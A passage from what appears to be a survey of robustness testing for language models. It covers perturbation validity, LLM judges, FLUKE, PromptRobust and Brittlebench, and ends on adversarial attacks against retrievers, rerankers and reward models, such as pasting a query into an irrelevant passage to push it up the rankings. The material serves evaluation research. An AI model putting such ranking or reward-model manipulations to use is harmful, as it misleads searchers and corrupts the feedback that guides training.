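| Valid among the 80 texts the model got right | All valid texts | Real errors | Error rate on valid texts |
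|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 40 | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | 20.0% |

In the last row, failures and successes are equally likely to be valid, so removing the invalid texts doesn't change the error rate. The 4.0 points left for synonyms are therefore a minimum. To find the real figure, annotators would also have to judge a random sample of the altered texts that the model classified correctly.

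Chen and colleagues suggest using the annotations instead as weights for averaging the scores at different degrees. For synonyms, the four degrees with both a score and an annotation would have weights of 0.44, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.14. The weighted average of their scores is 84.4, compared with 77.3 for malicious phonetic changes. Both are about one point below RobTest's final scores of 85.3 and 78.4, so the new weights hardly change the comparison. They only shift emphasis between degrees, which can't help much when most successful samples are invalid at every degree.

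Neither method can correct a worst-case score, because a single invalid version is enough to make a text count as a failure. If five versions of a review fool the model and each has a 20% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This chance varies between reviews because it depends on how many versions fool the model. To correct the score, someone has to check the versions of each text that fool the model until they find a valid one.

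### Comparing the degree with automatic filters

Chen and colleagues also compared the perturbation degree with three automatic filters: the number of grammatical errors, the similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and perplexity. They used each measure to sort the samples into five levels of predicted validity and calculated the share of samples at each level that the annotators had accepted. If a measure is good, this share should rise steadily from the lowest level to the highest. They report that the perturbation degree came closest to this, while the three filters gave inconsistent trends. They show the results only as a graph, without the exact numbers.

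Averaging the annotations over all the conditions gives a similar result for the degree, with the valid share falling from 88% at 0.05 to 81%, 70%, 63% and 56% at the heavier degrees. But the generator that produced a sample is a better predictor of its validity than the degree. Averaged over the degrees, the valid share is 9% for syntax, 25% for synonyms, 30% for contextual substitutes, 45% for malicious typos and at least 86% for each of the other seven conditions.

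The comparison therefore supports the objection to using one threshold for everything, but it doesn't show that similarity scores are useless within a single dimension. A pooled test penalises a similarity filter for rating misspelt texts and synonym swaps on the same scale. The filter might work quite well on synonym samples alone, as the stricter thresholds in TFAdjusted did. Chen and colleagues describe weighting by degree as an approximate solution and hope for better ones.

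### Using language models as judges

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) counts an altered question as equivalent to the original only if a language model judges that each follows from the other. Checking both directions matters because "I watched a comedy" follows from "I watched a romantic comedy", but not the other way round. Running this check on thousands of candidates would take too much compute, so attacks that generate that many use embedding similarity during the search and a language model only for the final check.

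This standard is stricter than RobTest's. It would reject the change from "I watch" to "We watch", which doesn't affect the label of a film review. For a classification task, the tester should instead ask the judge the two questions RobTest's annotators answered: whether the original label still holds, and whether the words that determine it have kept their meaning.

The share of samples judged valid depends heavily on what the judge is asked. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a word-substitution attack that needs only the model's output labels, and uses GPT-4o to judge samples that had fooled BERT. GPT-4o labelled each text and reported whether it fully understood the text. For two of the datasets, ten volunteers also labelled samples based on 50 original texts. The table gives the percentage of texts that received the official label and the percentage that GPT-4o reported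 understanding fully.

| Dataset | GPT-4o: originals | GPT-4o: altered texts | GPT-4o: "fully understood" | People: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 91.5 | 66.2 | 38.0 | 70.4 |
| AG's News | 89.4 | 87.4 | 15.5 | – |
| Yelp | 98.4 | 94.7 | 32.4 | – |
| IMDB | 93.3 | 91.9 | 68.0 | 90.6 |

On AG's News, GPT-4o gave the original label to 87.4% of the altered articles but fully understood only 15.5%. A tester could take either figure as the share of valid samples. Judging validity by the label alone is too lenient for RobTest's definition, because a long text contains many clues to the answer besides the altered words. In one restaurant review, the attack turned "top notch" service into "top buttocks", but the rest of the review still shows that the customer was happy.

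GPT-4o's labels seem close to those of the volunteers. Guo and colleagues tested five attacks on both MR and IMDB, and the two percentages were within about four points of each other in all ten cases. HLA, an older attack, also did by far the worst on IMDB according to both judges. However, GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different texts. On MR, the attacks could make at most 50 queries per review for GPT-4o's samples and 100 for the volunteers', and extra queries generally let an attack make smaller changes. Similar averages also don't show that GPT-4o and the volunteers would agree about the same text.

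A judge can be vulnerable to the attacks it is meant to check. When Guo and colleagues attacked a model from the GPT-4o family, they succeeded on 71.7% of the MR reviews, using at most 50 queries per review. Some of those successes probably came from invalid samples, but others must have been real mistakes by the model. If the judge makes the same mistake as the evaluated model, the tester will discard a valid sample and the error won't count in the score. A judge that comes from a different model family and played no part in generating the samples is less likely to make the same mistake.

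*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how judges go wrong. Crowd workers had rewritten reviews to change the opinion of the food or the service, and five other workers had labelled both versions. Two language models compared 529 pairs, including 89 failed edits, where the labellers saw no change in the intended opinion. In 92% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of labellers on whether an opinion had changed, about as often as one labeller agreed with the other four. Qwen3-32B agreed less often, in 77% to 84% of pairs, mainly because it reported changes that the labellers didn't see. When both models had to approve an edit, they rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs they approved were correct according to the labellers.

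A model can have high overall agreement and still miss many errors of one kind. In tests with planted errors, gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of edits that changed the strength of an opinion, but the two models together accepted at most 18%. Synonym attacks can introduce this kind of error. They may replace "great" with "acceptable", which doesn't reverse the sentiment but can make the original label wrong if the task is to predict a star rating.

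Judges can also be too strict. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), two annotators checked 50 examples from each dataset of word substitutions. Each accepted at least 88% of the examples approved by a language model, which was generally stricter than they were. Strict filtering leaves reliable samples, but it may remove the odd phrasings and misspellings that a robustness test needs. If it removes more samples from one dimension than from another, it can also make the first dimension look easier.

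Another danger is that a judge favors the intended label. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines tests built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, where one sentence is meant to be more acceptable than the other. It points out that a language model that follows the intended labels more closely than people do won't identify the labels people disagree with. The study therefore looks separately at the pairs whose labels people reject. If 95% of the samples in a set are valid, a judge that approves everything will agree with the annotators 95% of the time without finding any invalid samples.

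*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, based on whether the model matches the group of annotators at least as well as one of the group's members does. For a robustness test, it makes sense to run this check separately for each generator and to include enough invalid samples to measure how many the judge catches. In RobTest's annotations, nearly all the inflection and phonetic samples were valid, so a small human check would do for those, but the synonym, contextual and syntax samples need careful checking even at the lowest degrees of change.

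## FLUKE: variations written by a language model and checked by people

Even at the lightest degree of change, most of RobTest's successful synonym and syntax samples were invalid. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used a more capable generator, the language model GPT-4o, and had people check what it wrote. It also organised its tests by linguistic level, from single letters to whole dialects, instead of by family of attack. A separate group covered biases that models may have picked up in training.

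| Level | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orthography | spelling, capitalisation, punctuation | "beautiful" → "beautifull" |
| Morphology | derivation (words with a prefix or suffix), compounds | "new" → "brand-new" |
| Syntax | active to passive, swapped roles, added conjunctions | "Billy beat Tommy" → "Tommy was beaten by Billy" |
| Semantics | concepts (synonyms, broader or narrower words, invented words, idioms), negation | "They were afraid of the robots" → "They were not afraid of the robots" |
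| Discourse | linking words, appraisal (words that express a judgement) | "She turns her down" → "She coldly turns her down" |
| Language varieties | casual style, Singlish (Singaporean creole English) | "He would not say no" → "He dun wan say no" |
| Biases | old-fashioned words, regional names and objects, length | "Anna tried again" → "Dongxin tried again" |

FLUKE tests negation, dialect and length, which RobTest leaves out. Unlike CheckList, it doesn't need new tests for each task, because it uses nearly the same 17 prompts for all of them.

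### Writing and checking the variants

Each prompt describes one change and gives examples. For compounds, GPT-4o has to replace a word that has one root with one that has several. In "Joe raced against Steven because he thought it would be easy", it replaced "easy" with "a no-brainer". For variety, the researchers spread the variants over subtypes, such as five kinds of negation, and sometimes put a randomly chosen region or invented word in the prompt. They then counted the character edits in each variant and discarded any with more than expected.

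For the classification tasks, workers on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, checked the variants in two stages. In the first, they compared each variant with its original and judged whether it made the requested change and read fluently. They kept 93% of the casual rewrites, 86% of the Singlish ones (judged by people from Singapore), 73% of the negations, 59% of the swapped roles and 50% of the derivations. The paper gives no figures for orthography. The derivation figure may reflect a mix-up, because the paper describes this test as adding a prefix or suffix, while the annotator instructions it reproduces describe the reverse.

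In the second stage, workers chose the correct answer for each variant without seeing the original label. The researchers dropped variants that workers marked "neutral" or "not sure", and if workers picked a different label from the original, that label became the correct answer. Negation changed the label of 53% of the film-review sentences, and swapping roles changed 82% of the answers about whom a pronoun refers to. FLUKE therefore mixes invariance and directional tests, which CheckList keeps separate.

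For two tasks that require longer answers, the researchers skipped the first stage, used only the 13 most reliable changes and checked the answers themselves. One maths problem describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity teams, and asks how many students are not. The answer is 24 − 4 − 3 = 17. A variant says that those fractions are *not* on varsity teams, which changes the answer to 4 + 3 = 7, so the researchers kept it and updated the answer. They rejected a variant that replaced "blue" with the invented word "sprat" in a problem about counting blue birds, because nobody could tell whether sprat birds were blue.

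### Counting results that change

The final set has about 100 variants for each combination of change and task. Four of the six tasks are classification tasks: judging sentiment, resolving coreference (whom a pronoun refers to), detecting contradictions in dialogues, and finding and classifying names. The other two are solving school maths problems and writing text that follows checkable instructions, such as using exactly two bullet points.

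Otmakhova and colleagues tested three older models trained on each classification task (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), three general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1). They scored each model by its "unrobustness":

U = average of |m − o| × 100

Here o is 1 if the model is right on the original and 0 if it is wrong, and m is defined the same way for the variant. For names, o and m are F1 scores, which can also fall between 0 and 1.

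U counts improvements as well as failures. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right, then fails on 8 of those after the change but gets 6 of the other 10 right. Its accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, but U is 14. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that a model whose success depends on the wording is brittle whichever way its result changes. That is reasonable, but a high U doesn't necessarily indicate lower accuracy.

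### Which changes affect which tasks

The table gives U for each change, averaged over the models.

| Change | Sentiment | Coreference | Contradictions | Names | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalisation | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Punctuation | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Derivation | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | – | – |
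| Compounds | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | – | – |
| Active to passive | 6.8 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Swapped roles | 5.7 | 21.9 | 13.7 | 9.3 | – | – |
| Conjunctions | 2.1 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Concepts | 4.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Negation | 19.1 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Linking words | 4.3 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Appraisal | 14.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
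| Casual style | 5.5 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Singlish | 6.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Old-fashioned words | 3.5 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Regional names and objects | 6.0 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Length | 3.0 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 12.2 |

Negation has the highest U on four of the six tasks but hardly matters for recognising names, because "Reagan" still refers to a person when the sentence is negated. Capitalisation matters more for recognising names than for most other tasks. A tester who chose a few changes based on results from another task could easily miss the important ones.

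The passive affected coreference most, with U ranging from 9.5 for GPT-5 to 41.1 for T5. One likely reason is that it reverses the order of the two names, so a model that tends to pick the first name will switch its answer. The passive can also change how people read a pronoun, which the second-stage check is meant to catch. In "Billy beat Tommy and then he left", "he" is probably Billy, but in "Tommy was beaten by Billy and then he left", it could well be Tommy.

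The largest figure for names, 25.8 for regional changes, can be misleading because in most of these cases the models identified the new names more easily than the originals. The labels are also less certain than those for other tasks, with majority agreement among annotators averaging only 59%.

BERT's results for capitalisation look suspicious. The paper lists a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from small letters, but changing the capitals altered none of its results on sentiment or contradictions and gave a U of only 0.9 on names. A version that ignores capitals would produce results like these, so the researchers may have used one by mistake for those tasks.

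With only 100 texts per change, the results for individual models are imprecise. On maths problems with a negation, for example, GPT-5 had a U of 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 14) and GPT-4o had a U of 15 (9 to 23).

### Negation in newer models

Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the failures on negated maths problems to memorisation, since these problems have been public for years. A model may also misread a negation in a problem it has never seen. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested newer models for this weakness with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where repeating the original answer is always wrong. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude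 Sonnet 5.

Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models and found that negation weakens support for the original answer and strengthens support for a favourite alternative, such as Paris. The model still gives the original answer if support for it is strong enough. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because few people ask what is not the capital of Spain. A person might also take "not" for a slip. But the rates do show that negation still causes trouble for models released after those in FLUKE.

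### Reasoning models and larger models

The next table gives each model's average U for each task.

| Task | Older models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5.3–7.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Coreference | 11.9–13.2 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Contradictions | 7.8–8.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Names | 7.4–8.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
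| Maths | – | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Instructions | – | 10.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |

The two reasoning models did best on maths but worst on names. However, both ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model choose its words partly at random, while the general models ran at 0. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a text correctly on each run, two runs on the same unaltered text will give different results in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases. Otmakhova and colleagues don't report rerunning the originals, so randomness may account for some of DeepSeek R1's 13.0 on names. A tester should run the original texts twice and compare U with the rate at which results change between those runs.

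*The Brittle Compass* (2026), a study of Slovak news coverage of migration, found a similar pattern when it varied the prompt. In extracting locations, the reasoning and non-reasoning models had similar best scores, but the lowest score was 0.49 for the reasoning models and 0.77 for the non-reasoning models.

Warning GPT-5 about the change (for example, that a sentence had been turned from active to passive) lowered its U by only 0.2 points on average. Model size made more difference. On maths, U fell from 10.8 for the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 4.2 for the middle one, then rose to 5.5 for the largest. Between the smallest and largest models, U fell from 12 to 5 for concepts and from 16 to 6 for casual style, much as it did for spelling (10 to 2). The main exception was negation, where U fell only from 22 to 18. These figures don't fit well with Otmakhova and colleagues' conclusion that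 size helps only with superficial changes.

### Do fluent changes hurt more than noise?

Otmakhova and colleagues report that fluent changes affect models more than corrupted text does. For several changes, including spelling, the averages they cite leave out three of the six tasks (coreference, names and instructions), but the conclusion still holds when all six count equally. The figures in the table above give an average U of 4.7 for the three orthographic changes and 8.6 for four fluent changes that usually preserve the answer: the passive, concepts, casual style and Singlish.

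The comparison does not hold the amount of change equal, because a misspelling may alter one letter while a Singlish rewrite can alter most of a sentence. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order on altered multiple-choice questions. Noise such as typing errors, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points, while paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 9.3 points with noise and 5.7 with paraphrases. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, which makes a larger drop more likely for noise because that group contains more changes. In separate tests on two open models, accuracy fell further as the number of typing errors rose.

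Romanou and colleagues offer another explanation that also applies to FLUKE. A language model may standardise the wording when it paraphrases a question, which makes the question easier. If so, tests written by language models will underestimate how much trouble people's own phrasing causes.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared two of FLUKE's levels more directly. They tested 23 models on text in which a Llama model had replaced words with synonyms or rearranged sentences, using a grammatical parser to find possible rearrangements. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and rearrangements by 1.6. Synonyms also lowered scores more on the other two benchmarks. In FLUKE, the passive has a higher U than changes of concept on all six tasks.

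The amount of change may again explain the disagreement, since Kostić and colleagues replaced words throughout each question and its answers. Some of their items also look invalid, and they don't describe any human check. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". This is no longer the name of Maslow's theory, so even a student who knows the subject could hesitate. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) had a similar problem with rule-based changes to students' answers. Synonyms reduced a language model's reliability as a grader more than any other change, but in the two errors that the study examined, the synonym had altered the meaning or broken the grammar.

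Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU. They take this as evidence against the idea that larger models are more robust, but the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. One scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would give.

### One checked variant per text

FLUKE's variants read more like ordinary writing than most rule-made ones, but FLUKE does not search for variants that fool a particular model. Each original gets one variant of a given kind, so the results are closer to an average-case score than to a worst-case one. A model with a U of 5 for casual style might fail on many more texts if a tester tried a hundred casual versions of each, as RobTest does.

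GPT-4o both wrote the variants and took the test, so it may have had an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well it wrote each kind of change and how robust it was to that change. This doesn't show whether a model does better on its own text, because testing that would require variants by another writer. But GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on coreference, contradictions and names, so any advantage can't have been large. All the models may still do better on GPT-4o's tidy prose than on human writing, and the fluency check removes some of the awkward sentences that real users produce.

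Human checks also depend on careful definitions. One of FLUKE's example synonym swaps replaces "suspect" with "doubt". The swap works in "I suspect his motives", but "I suspect he lied" and "I doubt he lied" mean opposite things.

The annotation cost 7,233 euros, or about one euro for each of the 6,800 classification variants. At that price, checking the 7.7 million texts that RobTest's rule-based setting needs for one task would cost about eight million euros. FLUKE is affordable because people check the variants only once, as with AdvGLUE, but the items in both could leak into training data.

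Extending FLUKE to another language would require new prompts and new human checks, and the English results may not carry over. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in maths problems, found that models lost more accuracy in languages with little training data than in widely used ones.

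## Prompted large language models: altering the instruction or the input

Most of the tests described so far alter the text that a model has to classify. A chat model's prompt usually also contains an instruction, such as "Label this review positive or negative", and sometimes a few worked examples. A tester can alter any of these. An error in the instruction can affect the answers to every review that a company sends with it, not just one.

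Prompted models are also harder to score. Commercial services may hide the model's confidence in each label, so a generator can't use it to rank words. The model answers in free text, so the tester needs a way to recognise "I'd call this a favourable review" as "positive". And the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

### PromptRobust: seven attacks on the instruction

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark for altered instructions. It applies seven attacks to the instructions and leaves the input texts unchanged. The attacks are meant to simulate ordinary users' mistakes, not to make models break their safety rules. The benchmark covers 13 datasets for tasks ranging from sentiment analysis to translation and maths.

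They measured the damage with a performance drop rate:

drop rate = 1 − (score with the altered instruction ÷ score with the original)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the drop rate is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Because the measure is relative, it can combine accuracy with the scores used for translation and reading. It is also higher for weaker models when the loss in points is the same. A model that falls from 50% to 30% also loses 20 points but has a drop rate of 0.40.

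| Level | Attack | Change to the instruction | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | typing errors | 0.21 |
| Character | DeepWordBug | typing errors | 0.17 |
| Word | TextFooler | synonyms | 0.31 |
| Word | BERT-Attack | words that fit the context | 0.33 |
| Sentence | CheckList | a random string of letters and digits at the end | 0.12 |
| Sentence | StressTest | "and true is true" or a similar phrase at the end | 0.11 |
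| Semantic | Translation | an instruction written in another language, then translated into English | 0.22 |

Word substitutions caused the largest drops. The paper's introduction and an earlier version, *PromptBench* (2023), both give the average drop as 39%, but the paper's results show 31% and 33%. Those averages are also slightly below the plain means of the 13 datasets' figures, which are 34% and 35%.

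The models tested are now outdated. Average drop rates were 0.69 for Vicuna, 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for T5-large, and 0.08 for both UL2 and GPT-4. GPT-4's result isn't comparable with the others. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the instructions they had found by attacking ChatGPT. Instructions found by attacking one model rarely work well on another. Those that TextFooler found against ChatGPT had drop rates of only 0.04 on T5-large and 0.03 on UL2, so a direct attack on GPT-4 might have reduced its performance much more.

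Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop rate from about 0.33 to 0.21. The examples show the model what to do even when the instruction is garbled, so adding them is an easy safeguard.

An invalid instruction distorts a test more than an invalid review does, because it affects the results for a whole dataset, but it is also much easier to catch. For SST-2, the seven attacks produced 84 altered instructions per model, which made 73,248 inputs when combined with 872 reviews. A person can read 84 instructions in an hour or two. In a survey by Zhu and colleagues, at least 85% of participants found the altered instructions acceptable, although "acceptable" is a looser standard than still describing the same task.

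### Wrong answers and unrecognised ones

Vicuna's drop rate of 0.87 on QNLI means that its accuracy averaged at most 13%, far below guessing, so most of its responses probably contained no usable label. Failing to give a label is different from misunderstanding the text, although a company that needs a label would still count it as a failure.

Other studies have reported large effects from wording and layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt and scored the results in two ways. One used fixed rules, such as checking which answer option the model gave the highest probability.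 The other used a language model to judge whether each response matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper reports a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores spanning 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the true range was probably 1.7. The rankings of the four open models also became far more consistent across prompts, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

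Rule-based scoring can replace a judge model if the rules suit the kind of answer. On maths problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge (correlations of 0.959 and 0.965).

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, but they still found some when people checked the answers. Annotators read the answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 prompts. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some prompts and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay steady despite these changes because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. A company can therefore rely on the average to compare models, but it doesn't show whether a customer will get the right answer to a particular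 question.

### Separating the alteration from chance

As with FLUKE, a tester should run the original prompts twice to see how many answers change by chance. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers (3%) change. The tester then adds typing errors to the prompts, and 80 answers (8%) differ from the first run. Only the difference, 5 percentage points, can be attributed to the typing errors.

The margin of error on this difference is about 2 points either way with 1,000 prompts, so the typing errors clearly had an effect. With 100 prompts and the same percentages, it is about 6 points, and the whole difference could be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures this randomness in the same way, by drawing new answers to the same questions. It also recommends comparing results question by question, which can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing two overall scores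 can.

To claim that a change has *no* effect, a tester needs an equivalence test, because a small study may miss a real difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests eight models on the American law school admission exam, uses an equivalence test to check whether the data can rule out differences of more than 2 points among three prompt conditions.

Comparing an altered prompt with a rerun of the original shows whether the alteration matters, but not why. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. The model was sensitive to rewording in general, and these figures provide no evidence that it was especially sensitive to gender.

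Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any targeted change with a harmless paraphrase that alters the same share of the text. When they increased the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the rate at which a small Llama model changed its advice on whether patients could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%.

They then re-examined a study that reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. Across 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 effects were larger than the variation between reruns, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. The method can still detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the small model's answer changed in 87% of cases.

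Comparison with reruns shows whether the model is sensitive to typing errors at all, while comparison with paraphrases shows whether it is more sensitive to them than to other rewording. In the invented example, suppose harmless paraphrases of the same size change 7% of answers. The model is still sensitive to typing errors, because they change 8% of answers, well above the 3% from reruns, and users who make them will get less consistent answers. But the tester shouldn't report a specific weakness to typing errors, since harmless paraphrases have nearly the same effect. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, especially in medical texts, which would make a real weakness harder to detect.

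### Brittlebench and recent models

Romanou and colleagues report some of the most recent figures for commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, though both developers have since released newer models. Their benchmark, Brittlebench, applies four groups of changes to questions: word-level noise, padding, added context and paraphrases. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

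The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
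| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

Word-level noise affected all the models to a similar extent. Padding hardly affected the two commercial models but greatly reduced the performance of some open ones. This difference also explains why, among the six open models, padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking more than splitting words did. Overall, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

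By default, the typing-error generator gives each word a 50% chance of an error, which is more noise than most users would produce. Even so, typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on MMLU by only about 2%. Combining changes can lower accuracy far more. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score. It starts from the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, p, and separates two kinds of variation:

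variation between questions = variance of p

variation within questions = average of p × (1 − p)

brittleness = variation within questions ÷ total variation

Suppose a model gets every version of two questions right, half the versions of a third, and none of a fourth. The shares of correct answers are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The variance between questions is 0.172 and the variance within them is 0.0625, for a total of 0.234. Brittleness is the within-question share of that total, 0.0625 ÷ 0.234, or 27%. It was about 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the commercial ones.

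This score is harder to interpret than the drop in accuracy, and it can mislead anyone who reads it as a failure rate. If a model answers 98% of the versions of every question correctly, its accuracy doesn't vary between questions, so its brittleness is 100% even though it fails on only 2% of the versions. More generally, the score rises when a model has mastered the hard questions and makes only scattered mistakes. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, and acknowledge that any randomness in the answers adds to the score.

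### Are larger or reasoning models steadier?

Larger models were more robust in some Brittlebench tests but not in others. Llama 3.1 70B lost less accuracy than the 8B version in the three groups above, and about half as much under padding. However, Qwen3 8B lost more than twice as much under padding as the 4B version. Size made little difference to the accuracy lost under word-level noise.

Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning step by step before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust to three kinds of word-level noise. The model got more questions right with reasoning, but noise still lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without it. A judge model also rated the written reasoning as worse under noise. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than they would be with the model at its best.

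Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that skill at the task matters more to robustness than the type of model. They ran nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, with 24 variations of each prompt, including paraphrases, random added text and changes of temperature. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

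This link is partly automatic, since a model that always answers correctly also always gives the same answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this by calculating how often 24 independent answers would agree by chance. On IMDB film reviews, where the models scored 95% to 97%, chance agreement was 33% to 54% and actual agreement was 81% to 94%.

But the comparison assumes that every review is equally difficult. If most reviews are easy for a model and a few are hard, its errors will cluster in the hard ones, as RoBERTa's did in RobTest, and its answers will agree more often than expected by chance. Agreement above the baseline therefore shows that reviews differ in difficulty, not that skill produces robustness.

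Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it will improve along with performance, but their own results are a reason for caution. On IMDB, an easy task by current standards, the models changed their answers on 6% to 19% of reviews. Models with nearly equal accuracy can also differ greatly in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b was robust on 78% of examples and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracy differed by only one point. Someone choosing between those two would learn far more from a robustness test than from their accuracy. The study also did not test commercial models or use attacks that search for a model's weaknesses.

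According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, training on varied instructions raises average performance but does little to reduce sensitivity to wording.

### Models that score texts

Some language models output a number instead of an answer. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's responses, often to guide the chatbot's training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested all three types with similar attacks in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

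A robust scoring model keeps good texts above bad ones. If someone searches for "how to descale a kettle", a passage on the history of tea should not reach the top of the results just because its author pasted the query into it. An attack succeeds against a retriever or reranker if an altered irrelevant passage ranks first, and against a reward model if a response that people rejected outscores the one they preferred.

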